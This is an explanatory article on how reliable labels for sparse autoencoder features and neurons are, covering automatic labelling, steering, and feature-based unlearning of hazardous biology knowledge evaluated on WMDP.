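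A few unusual sentences also filled many of the top-ten places. One Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was among the ten strongest activators for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of questions filled 48 percent of these places. Neuron 221's song theme may therefore be due more to song questions being unusual than to the neuron itself. Unusual sentences can't fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10 percent.

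A topic search can easily make a feature seem specific to the topic when it isn't. If a researcher reads top examples only from scripture, for instance, every example will be scripture, whatever the feature represents. The examples should come from a broad dataset, preferably from several sources that the researcher reads separately.

### A neuron whose top examples depend on the amount of text

Even within a single source of text, the apparent theme of a feature's top examples can depend on how much text a researcher searches. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model (layer 1, neuron 111) that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". They warn that someone who read only its 20 strongest examples would miss nearly all of this variety.

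The neuron was first studied on 300 million tokens. In a search of 10 billion, 16 of the top 20 examples were the fragment "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* ("beauty"). A researcher labeling the neuron from the top examples in the larger search would therefore have seen a more consistent theme but chosen a worse label. Those 20 examples are one in every 500 million tokens, and searching more text makes the top examples more extreme but not more representative.

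### Reading weaker activations

A better method is to read examples from every level of activation. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The score combined several ratings:

- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
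- how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it (0 to 5)
- how well the tokens that the feature promotes fitted it (0 to 3), with an extra point if the ones that didn't fit were clearly weaker
- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3)

The maximum score was 14, because full marks for promoted tokens ruled out the extra point. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't suggest what the neuron represented. This is good evidence that the features were more than a theme in the top examples, although it comes from one reader and a one-layer model.

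Stronger activations fitted the features' interpretations better than weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's direction may differ slightly from the concept's. For example, suppose religion has the direction (1, 0) and law has (0, 1), but the autoencoder learns (0.98, 0.2) for religion. A passage with religion at strength 10 gives an activation of 9.8, and one with law at strength 10 gives 2. The strongest examples would all be religious, while the weak ones would include legal text. If legal passages were ten times as common as religious ones, the feature would fire on law far more often than on religion.

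Sampling from equal intervals of activation strength also gives rare, strong activations as much weight as common, weak ones. A researcher who wants to learn what a feature usually fires on can instead sample from deciles, which divide its firings into ten groups of equal size. In a study of features from Gemma-2-2B, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the lower activations, which looked much noisier than the top ones, made up more than 98 percent of all firings.

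Neither method reliably finds a rare second meaning. If 1 percent of a feature's firings are on something unrelated, a random sample of 20 firings will miss it 82 percent of the time. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at the strongest examples in text where the supposed concept hardly appears. For a religion feature, that text might be computer code, recipes and sports reports.

### Automatic labels

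People can't read examples for millions of features, so language models usually write the labels. OpenAI researchers introduced the standard method in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a cheaper version for sparse autoencoders:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
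2. Choose 40 examples for each feature, each 32 tokens long, and mark the tokens that activate it.
3. Ask a language model to describe what the examples have in common.
4. Give the description to a language model and test how well it can predict where the feature fires.

Labeling a million features costs about 200 dollars. The short examples suit features that depend on a few words, but Paulo and colleagues expect them to work badly for features that need more context. That would include any feature whose activation builds up over a long religious passage.

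There are three main ways to carry out the fourth step.

| Method | What the scoring model receives besides the label | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage | How strongly the feature fires on each token |
| Detection | A group of passages | Which passages the feature fires on |
| Fuzzing | Passages with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature |

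A simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, since a label that identifies the right words but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

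### A detection test with ten passages

EleutherAI, which developed this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test has ten passages. Three contain "don't stop", two contain "won't stop", two contain "bus stop", and three don't contain the word at all. The feature fires on the first five. If the scoring model applies each label correctly, the results are:

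| Label | Passages that fit the label | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

Papers on automatic labels usually call the sensitivity column precision and the specificity column recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of where the feature fires.

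If random text replaces the two "bus stop" passages, it will rarely contain "stop", so the label "the word 'stop'" is correct for all ten passages even though it is too broad. The label that is too narrow is still correct for only eight. Most detection tests use random text. If a feature fires only on Christian text, the label "religion" could score almost perfectly, because few random passages discuss any other faith. EleutherAI has experimented with harder passages that activate features with similar directions.

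The choice of examples in the second step also affects the labels. For each of more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues tested labels on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 that didn't. Labels based on the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out passages that didn't activate the feature, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Labels based on examples from the whole range covered more of the weaker activations but were sometimes too broad to be useful. A test that used only the strongest activations would not have shown this difference.

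A high score also doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights, the resulting features had a higher median score for automatic labels than the trained model's features. Many of them fired on a single token, which made them easy to describe and predict. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that when a test relies on a one-sentence label, a low score could come from either a bad label or a feature that is hard to interpret.

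### How often the labels are wrong

The first large set of automatic labels did badly when Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested it on new text in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They took 300 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6 percent of the neurons had. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched ordinary text for strings on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those strings fitted the label.

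The neurons fired on 64 percent of the phrases that fitted their labels, but only 50 percent of the strings they fired on fitted the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, but a topic search that counts every firing treats a neuron or feature the same way.

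Huang and colleagues explain how such labels could score so well in simulation. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001. The simulation test used five of the neuron's strongest examples, which would all contain "2000", and five random passages. If one random passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5 percent, so the label would nearly always get a perfect score.

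More recent labels are better, but many still have problems. As part of an autumn 2025 research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written, using EleutherAI's Delphi software, for the first 50 features of a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed at least one of the researchers' criteria.

| Problem | Labels | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
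| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | The label doesn't match the range of text that activates the feature |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | One feature anticipates a next token related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for what the researchers described in 14 |

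With only 50 labels, the true failure rate could reasonably be between about 26 and 52 percent. Three of the failures concerned readability, and the rest, 32 percent of the labels, misdescribed the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne connect the first kind of failure to the poor sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in many interpretable features.

### An agent that tests its labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could run experiments before choosing a label. It wrote passages that should activate a feature and passages that shouldn't, and it sampled weaker activations. In one case, the agent tested whether a feature fired on any mention of "video". It didn't fire on sentences about music videos, so the agent concluded that the feature represented recorded evidence.

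On 27 features, the agent's labels scored slightly below Delphi's. Labels by human experts, who could use the same kinds of tests, scored much lower.

| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The embedding score measures how similar the vectors of the label and the activating passages are in a separate text model. One feature fires on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". A human expert's label covered all three phrases and got a detection score of 59 percent. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", named only one of them but got 97.5 percent.

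Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence that the features limit how well any label can score. That may explain why Delphi and the agent scored about the same, but it can't explain the experts' results, since such a limit would apply equally to everyone. The experts did about as well as the others on embedding, where no language model has to follow the label's instructions, so it seems more likely that the scoring model had trouble applying detailed labels.

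The agent also learned which kinds of labels scored well. On one feature, it rewrote its label 45 times without running any more experiments, which raised the score by about 2 percent. A simple program that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result did better than both Delphi and the agent.

Other researchers report more success. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing hypotheses and test them with controlled prompts. Its labels were better than those written in a single step. The evaluation combined several measures, which may have been more sensitive to the effect of the extra experiments than Delphi's scores were. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free text with a structured language for describing features, and the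 resulting labels were as accurate as ordinary ones but more concise and consistent. A fixed format makes it easier to see what a label covers, though it can't correct for unrepresentative examples.

### Whether the illusion applies to autoencoder features

These problems may be partly specific to neurons, rather than shared by sparse autoencoder features. The blinded scores from the one-layer model support this, and Paulo and colleagues found that autoencoder features also scored well above neurons in larger models, even when they counted only the most active neurons at each token.

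The BERT study is also less informative about ordinary MLP neurons than it first appears, because its "neurons" were coordinates of the model's hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues explain that nothing encourages a model to align its features with the coordinates of the residual stream. So it is unsurprising that BERT's coordinates looked no more meaningful than random directions.

Another advantage of autoencoder features is that they are usually inactive. Every sentence has some value along a BERT coordinate, so every source has ten top-activating sentences. A religion feature might not fire on a collection of recipes, and a researcher would then know there was nothing to interpret. If it did fire, its maximum on the recipes could be compared with its maximum on religious text. This comparison would not have been enough in BERT, where the activations of the top ten sentences from two sources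 overlapped in 38 percent of cases.

But an autoencoder feature is still a direction that people name after examples from a particular dataset. Ahsan and Wallace's "vehicle maintenance" feature, which fired on heart valve replacements in hospital notes, is an example of the BERT illusion in a sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues cite the BERT study, feature absorption, and interpretable features in random models as reasons to be cautious about interpretability methods.

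Paulo and colleagues found little difference between using examples from the autoencoder's own training data and using examples from another dataset. This is reassuring for general web text, but it doesn't show that labels based on web text will hold in hospital notes or scripture, which differ much more from web text.

### How stable the labels are

Recent work suggests that a feature's stability depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), autoencoders trained on text unfamiliar to the language model learned features that varied with the random starting point and generalized poorly to other datasets. Training on text the model had generated made the features more consistent than training on instruction data did, but the advantage over ordinary web text was smaller.

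*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared stable features, which reappeared when training was repeated, with unstable ones, which didn't. Among features with fairly accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of the labels for unstable features and 32.0 percent of those for stable ones. A feature whose label is about spelling may therefore be specific to one training run. Labels that describe phrases or expressions are a better sign of stability, though they don't show that the feature represents a subject.

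Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that small, deliberately chosen edits to the input could change which features fired while barely affecting the model's own activations.

Some of this instability may come from interpreting features one at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that lie along curved surfaces in the space of activations. An autoencoder can cover such a surface with features in many equally good ways, much as a map can be divided into different sets of regions. Each feature's examples might then suggest a misleading theme, even though the features make sense as a group. If religion has this kind of structure, the researcher should look at what the features cover together instead of reading each feature's top examples separately.

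### Describing the activations directly

Natural-language autoencoders describe activations without using top-activating examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation vector and writes a description of it in English. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

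If $\mathbf{x}$ is the original vector, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average vector, then the share of the variation that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average vector would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Initially training the first copy on summaries of text gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

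These descriptions cover everything that stands out at one token, whereas a feature label is supposed to describe a single direction across all tokens. Someone looking for a religion feature could use them to check whether the model's activity contains religious content at tokens where a candidate feature fires only weakly, but would still have to test the feature itself.

The descriptions also contain false details. For instance, when a passage mentions a historical dynasty, the description might name a king who doesn't appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general themes were usually right and claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

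Accurate reconstruction can't rule out these errors. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, reconstruction accuracy measures how closely vectors match, not whether claims are true. Naming the wrong king could still help the second copy rebuild a vector that represents the dynasty.

Still, the descriptions can reveal information that a model doesn't readily report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by asking Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of bloggers, the historical period of books, and the native language of people writing in English. The model received either the text or descriptions of its activations at four to eight random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking the question.

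A simpler alternative is to keep the examples and search them directly. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) stored 26 million activation vectors from about 3,900 documents, with the surrounding text. Given a new vector, an agent looks up the most similar ones, identifies a theme in their text, removes the corresponding direction and searches again. This method found more of the main concepts in a passage than labelled autoencoder features did, and described them more specifically.

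The method still depends on which texts are available. It initially did poorly on summaries of US Congress bills because the stored documents contained little legal text, so even the closest matches were about other topics. After Balasubramanian and Feizi added a small set of legal documents, the agent could identify what the bills were about.

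## Whether the model uses the feature that was located

A researcher can make three claims about a feature that fires on religious text. The weakest is that the feature reflects a pattern in the text. A stronger claim is that the model learned to compute it, and the strongest is that the model's output depends on it. A feature for the word "mosque" supports only the weakest claim, because each word enters the model as its own vector, and telling vectors apart requires no learning. A model could also compute something about religion that its later layers ignore, in which case the second claim would be true but not the third.

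### Features in models with random weights

Bricken and colleagues tested how much of their dictionary came from the text alone. As a control, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which kept the individual weights but removed the order learned in training. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

Many of the new dictionary's features fired on a single token. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text has by itself. This is good evidence that the model learned some of the features in the original dictionary, but a feature for a single word may not result from training.

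A later comparison used much larger models and gave a less reassuring result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread. For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 features, and the researchers scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

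They also ran the trained models with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that "God" looked different each time. The label scores fell to near chance. This suggests why the random models did so well: they still give every "God" the same starting vector, which an autoencoder can learn to recognise. If an activation vector is a sum of features with strengths $s_i$ and directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

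$$W\mathbf{x} = W\sum_i s_i\, \mathbf{d}_i = \sum_i s_i\, (W\mathbf{d}_i).$$

Multiplying by a matrix changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so features that were present in the input are still there afterwards. Real models also contain other kinds of steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers with such steps preserve this structure and may make it sparser.

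The features of trained and random models did differ in how many tokens they responded to. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy of the feature is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A feature that fires only on "God" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on "God", "prayer", "church" and "mosque" has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, though, because entropy was also high when the token vectors kept changing.

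Heap and colleagues' result means that a high label score is not evidence that the model computed the feature, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Labels from an outside source can provide clearer evidence. For example, Simon and Zou's features matched well over a hundred protein concepts in a trained model and none in a shuffled one.

People looking for topic features can run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. Religious text contains words such as "church" and "prayer", so single-token features in the random model will probably separate it from recipes. A feature of the trained model is more interesting if it separates the two better than these do, especially when the religious passages don't contain such words.

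### What activates a feature and what it promotes

An autoencoder learns only from activations, so a feature's effects on the model's output are independent evidence about the feature. Bricken and colleagues used this evidence when they ablated the Arabic and DNA features. But a feature can promote output that differs from the text that activates it.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and financial competition. Amplifying it promoted the concept of war. The two are related, since people write about trade wars and bidding wars. A topic search with business news could find this feature and label it "business competition", but someone who used it to steer the model towards business would get text about war.

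Labels usually describe only the text that activates a feature, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of describing the feature's effect on the model's output. One took the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights. The other set the feature to a high value on 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. GPT-4o-mini then turned each list of tokens into a label.

They tested each label in two ways:

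- **Input.** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if activations were higher on average for the first five.
- **Output.** The model continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature amplified, and again with each of two random features amplified. The label passed if a language model could use it to pick out the right set of continuations, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

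For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, 49.2 percent of the ordinary labels passed the output test, compared with 56.5 percent of labels from logit weights and 54.9 percent of labels from forced activations. The ordinary labels generally did better on the input test, and labels that drew on both kinds of evidence did best overall.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and in another 23 the two described different but compatible aspects of the feature. For example, one feature fires on political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. All 100 features had labels that passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

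Output labels can also reveal features that a search over topic text would never find. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that appeared to be dead and built prompts from the tokens these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features in the residual stream and 9 percent of those in the MLP layers. In most cases, the beginning-of-text marker followed by one token was enough. Prompts this unusual don't show that the features would activate on ordinary writing, but a feature that doesn't activate on the topic text isn't necessarily meaningless.

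### Reading a feature from the weights

A more recent method doesn't use any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate which tokens a feature promotes from the model's weights and ask whether those tokens belong together. They use three metrics:

1. **Spelling.** The ten most promoted tokens should have similar spellings, as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust" do.
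2. **Similarity in the model.** The model's own vectors for the ten tokens should point in similar directions.
3. **Concentration.** The feature should promote a few tokens strongly instead of many tokens weakly. The metric is the entropy of its effect on the top 100 tokens.

A feature counts as semantic if it passes all three. On average across layers, 24.01 percent of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62 percent in Gemma-2-9B. In both models, the rate was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from near zero in the early layers to over 50 percent in the last.

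These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through each model, so half of that layer's features pass each metric. The share passing all three would be 12.5 percent if the metrics were independent and 50 percent if they always agreed. We therefore can't conclude from these results that only a quarter of features have meanings. The pattern across layers is more robust, since it hardly changed when Liu and Deng moved the thresholds.

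The spelling metric also works better for features about a single word than for features about a topic. A feature that promotes "freezer", "frozen" and "cold" passed, probably because its top ten tokens include several forms of "freeze". A religion feature that promotes "monk", "altar" and "Quran" could easily fail because those words are spelled so differently. The low rates in Gemma's middle layers are therefore not evidence against topic features in those layers.

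Llama's results show why the tokens a feature recognises need to be examined separately from the tokens it promotes. When Liu and Deng looked at the tokens recognised, the pass rate was very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Llama uses different vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them, so an early feature can recognise "church" and still have logit weights with no obvious theme. Gemma uses the same vectors for both, and its two pass rates followed similar curves.

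To check the predictions from the weights, Liu and Deng ablated semantic features on the text that activated each most strongly. They compared each with a feature that had failed the metrics but fired on the same token and had a contribution of similar size. Ablating the semantic feature had the larger effect on the score of its most promoted token in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The matching matters because removing any large enough vector changes the output somewhat.

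Features can also influence the output without promoting any recognisable words. Some change which tokens the next layer's attention focuses on. Liu and Deng used features' weights to select candidates for this role, and ablating those candidates changed attention far more than ablating matched features did. A religion feature might help the model find an earlier mention of a saint without promoting religious words.

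### Choosing a feature for steering

If steering a religion feature to a high value makes the model write about God, the feature's direction can produce such text, but the model might still rely on something else when it writes about God normally. Ablating the feature tests more directly whether the model relies on it, but can miss that reliance if other features carry the same information.

Researchers have often chosen features for steering by their labels, which describe what activates them. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that simple alternatives steered models better than features did. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this was largely because of which features were chosen. A feature's influence on the output predicted how well it would steer, while its activation on input text predicted very little. Choosing features more carefully closed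 most of the gap.

A topic search ranks features by their activation on input text, so its top-ranked feature may be a poor choice for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the usual practice of choosing the features with the highest statistical scores and found that it did not pick the best ones for steering. Features whose directions resembled a direction fitted to labelled examples often worked about as well. The paper connects this to feature splitting, which can leave several related features with similar effects.

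Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how closely other features' directions crowd around each feature. This measure partly predicted how hard they had to push a feature to get a fixed change in behaviour, with rank correlations as strong as −0.546. In Qwen3-8B, it helped predict whether a feature could steer the model at all, but not which of the responsive features needed the smallest push. It was less predictive in the deeper layers of both models they studied. A researcher could use the measure to shorten a list of candidates, but would still have to steer with each remaining one.

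As in a topic search, the researcher should then measure the winning feature again on new prompts.

### Suppressing features for hazardous biology

Researchers can test whether a model uses topic features by suppressing them and checking which questions it can no longer answer correctly. They have tried this most often with hazardous biology, because developers want models that can't help people cause harm. They usually measure the effect with the 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

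Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, searched for features in two small Gemma models as follows:

1. Measure how often each feature fires on hazardous-biology text and on Wikipedia text.
2. Discard features that fire on more than a set share of Wikipedia tokens, such as 1 percent.
3. Rank the rest by how often they fire on the hazardous text, and keep the top 10, 20 or 50.
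4. Whenever one of these features fires, clamp it, which means holding it at a fixed value. In this case the value was negative.

Farrell and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, to be reasonably sure that it knew the answers. The older Gemma model met this standard on 172 questions. But for 39 of them, it also chose the right option in every order without seeing the question. It must have identified the answer from the options alone, perhaps by their length, since the longest option is correct in 42 percent of the WMDP biology questions.

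In a case study, the researchers took a feature that fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, and clamped it while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Clamping it to zero, which is ordinary ablation, had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct option a probability above 99 percent. That probability began to fall when they clamped the feature to between −10 and −15. At about −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99 percent. Its performance on unrelated questions did not drop even at −30.

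The failure of ordinary ablation suggests that the model didn't need this feature to answer the question. Other features may have carried the same information, or the answer may never have depended on it. The success of clamping to −20 is hard to interpret because a feature's activation is never negative in normal use. If the feature has an activation of 5 on some token, ablation changes the vector by 5 units, and clamping to −20 changes it by 25. A change that large can disrupt an answer even if the model didn't use the feature to produce it.

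Clamping other, randomly chosen features that were active on the same question either left the answer intact or caused large side effects. Only clamping features related to biology removed the answer without such side effects, which provides some reassurance that the effect was specific to them.

Clamping several features at once produced about as much unlearning in the newer Gemma model as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) did. RMU retrains a model so that its activations become meaningless on hazardous text but stay the same on Wikipedia text. Clamping harmed the model's answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but raised its prediction loss on ordinary web text less.

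The unrelated subjects were US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so the test couldn't detect damage to ordinary biology. Such damage is likely, because Wikipedia text is too unlike biology papers to screen out features for biology in general. The feature in the case study is one of these general features, since natural selection is a standard topic in school biology textbooks.

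### Detecting a topic without using it

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the features' directions mattered. They kept the biology features as detectors, but each time one fired, they clamped a random feature instead. In the newer Gemma model, this produced much less forgetting and higher prediction loss. In the older one, the random features worked as well as the biology features.

In the older model, then, detecting biology text and pushing the model hard in almost any direction was enough to reduce correct answers. This is useful for preventing answers, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the biology features. Without the swap, the drop in correct answers would have looked like proof that it does.

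Some later methods separate detection from intervention. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried two changes on Gemma-2-2B. One raised the activation at which clamping starts, so that barely active features didn't trigger it. The other, a "refusal clamp", clamped a different feature, whose label relates to refusal, when any of the selected biology features fired.

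| Method | Correct on hazardous biology | Correct on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamping with a higher threshold | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Guessing would give 25 percent, so the refusal clamp removed nearly all of the measurable knowledge, but it also reduced general knowledge the most. Both the clamped model and the RMU model produced gibberish when given an adversarial prompt meant to extract an answer. The biology features only triggered the refusal clamp, so its success doesn't show that they normally help the model to answer.

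The comparison with RMU is also uneven. Khoriaty and colleagues chose features by comparing hazardous biology with safe biology, but trained RMU with Wikipedia as the text to preserve. They acknowledge that this may slightly favour their method on subjects close to biology.

With any of these methods, a single mention of a virus in a history essay could trigger clamping. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, reduced this risk with "dynamic guardrails", which first calculate the share of tokens in the whole input on which at least one selected feature fires. The method clamps the selected features only if this share is higher than for 95 percent of Wikipedia passages, and it then clamps all of them at every token. If the cutoff were 20 percent, for example, an essay in which the features fire on 5 of 100 tokens would be unaffected, while a question in which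 they fire on 40 of 100 would trigger clamping.

With the guardrails, the newer Gemma model still correctly answered 29.64 percent of the hazardous-biology questions it had reliably known, compared with 50.00 percent with RMU and 59.22 percent with Farrell and colleagues' method. Each result is from the setting that removed the most knowledge while keeping at least 99 percent of the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects. The guardrails kept 99.34 percent.

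Muhamed and colleagues describe their selected features as causally important, based on a formula for how much the output would change if feature $j$ were ablated:

$$\text{influence}_j = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{u}_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} \times \text{average of } f_j^2$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature's activation, $\mathbf{u}_j$ is the change in the output per unit of activation, and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the output. The formula assumes that $\mathbf{u}_j$ is the same in every context. The selection method uses only the average squared activation, which is easy to measure. But if a feature has no effect on the output, its $\mathbf{u}_j$ is zero, so its influence is zero however large its activations are. Comparing squared activations on two kinds of text can therefore show where a feature has more influence only if the feature affects the output.

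### Building the change into the weights

Clamping happens while the model runs, so anyone with a copy of the model can switch it off. Ashuach and colleagues therefore retrained the model using the features they had found with CRISP. The training lowers those features' activations on text about expert-level virology and keeps the model's activations on general biology text close to the originals. A third objective preserves fluent writing about the subject.

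They used half of the test questions to choose settings and kept the other half for the final results. They also tested knowledge of ordinary biology at school and college level. An AI model rated fluency from 0 to 2.

| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
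| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, unchanged | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP did much less damage to ordinary biology than RMU in both models. This is stronger evidence of precision than results on history or geography, although the loss of fluency in Llama shows that the change had side effects. It is still hard to tell how much of the forgetting came from the features themselves, because retraining the weights can also affect other parts of the activations. The researchers also note that some of the knowledge may survive elsewhere.

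Two of the features selected in Gemma had public labels about flowers and a financial crisis, respectively. When Ashuach and colleagues looked at more examples, they found that the "flower" feature also fires on text about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on text about poisoning and terrorism. Someone choosing features by their labels would have left both out. Suppressing them might also affect what the model writes about flowers or banking, which the biology and virology tests wouldn't detect.

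### Whether a larger dictionary helps

Farrell and colleagues suggested that larger dictionaries with more specific features might reduce side effects. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi tested this in November 2026 on four models, using invented authors instead of biology. They trained the models on facts about the invented authors, then tried to make the models forget one author at a time by suppressing the 50 to 500 features most specific to that author.

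Their measure, selectivity, is the increase in prediction loss on the target author divided by the increase on the other authors. Higher is better, and 1 means the loss rose equally on both.

| Model | Parameters | About 4,000 features | About 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 1.08 | 5.52 |
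| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two largest models considerably but not the smallest. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, the larger dictionaries also had less overlap between the features active on the target author and those active on other authors. Hatua and colleagues take this as a sign that larger dictionaries separate the relevant knowledge better if the model is big enough to have separated it itself.

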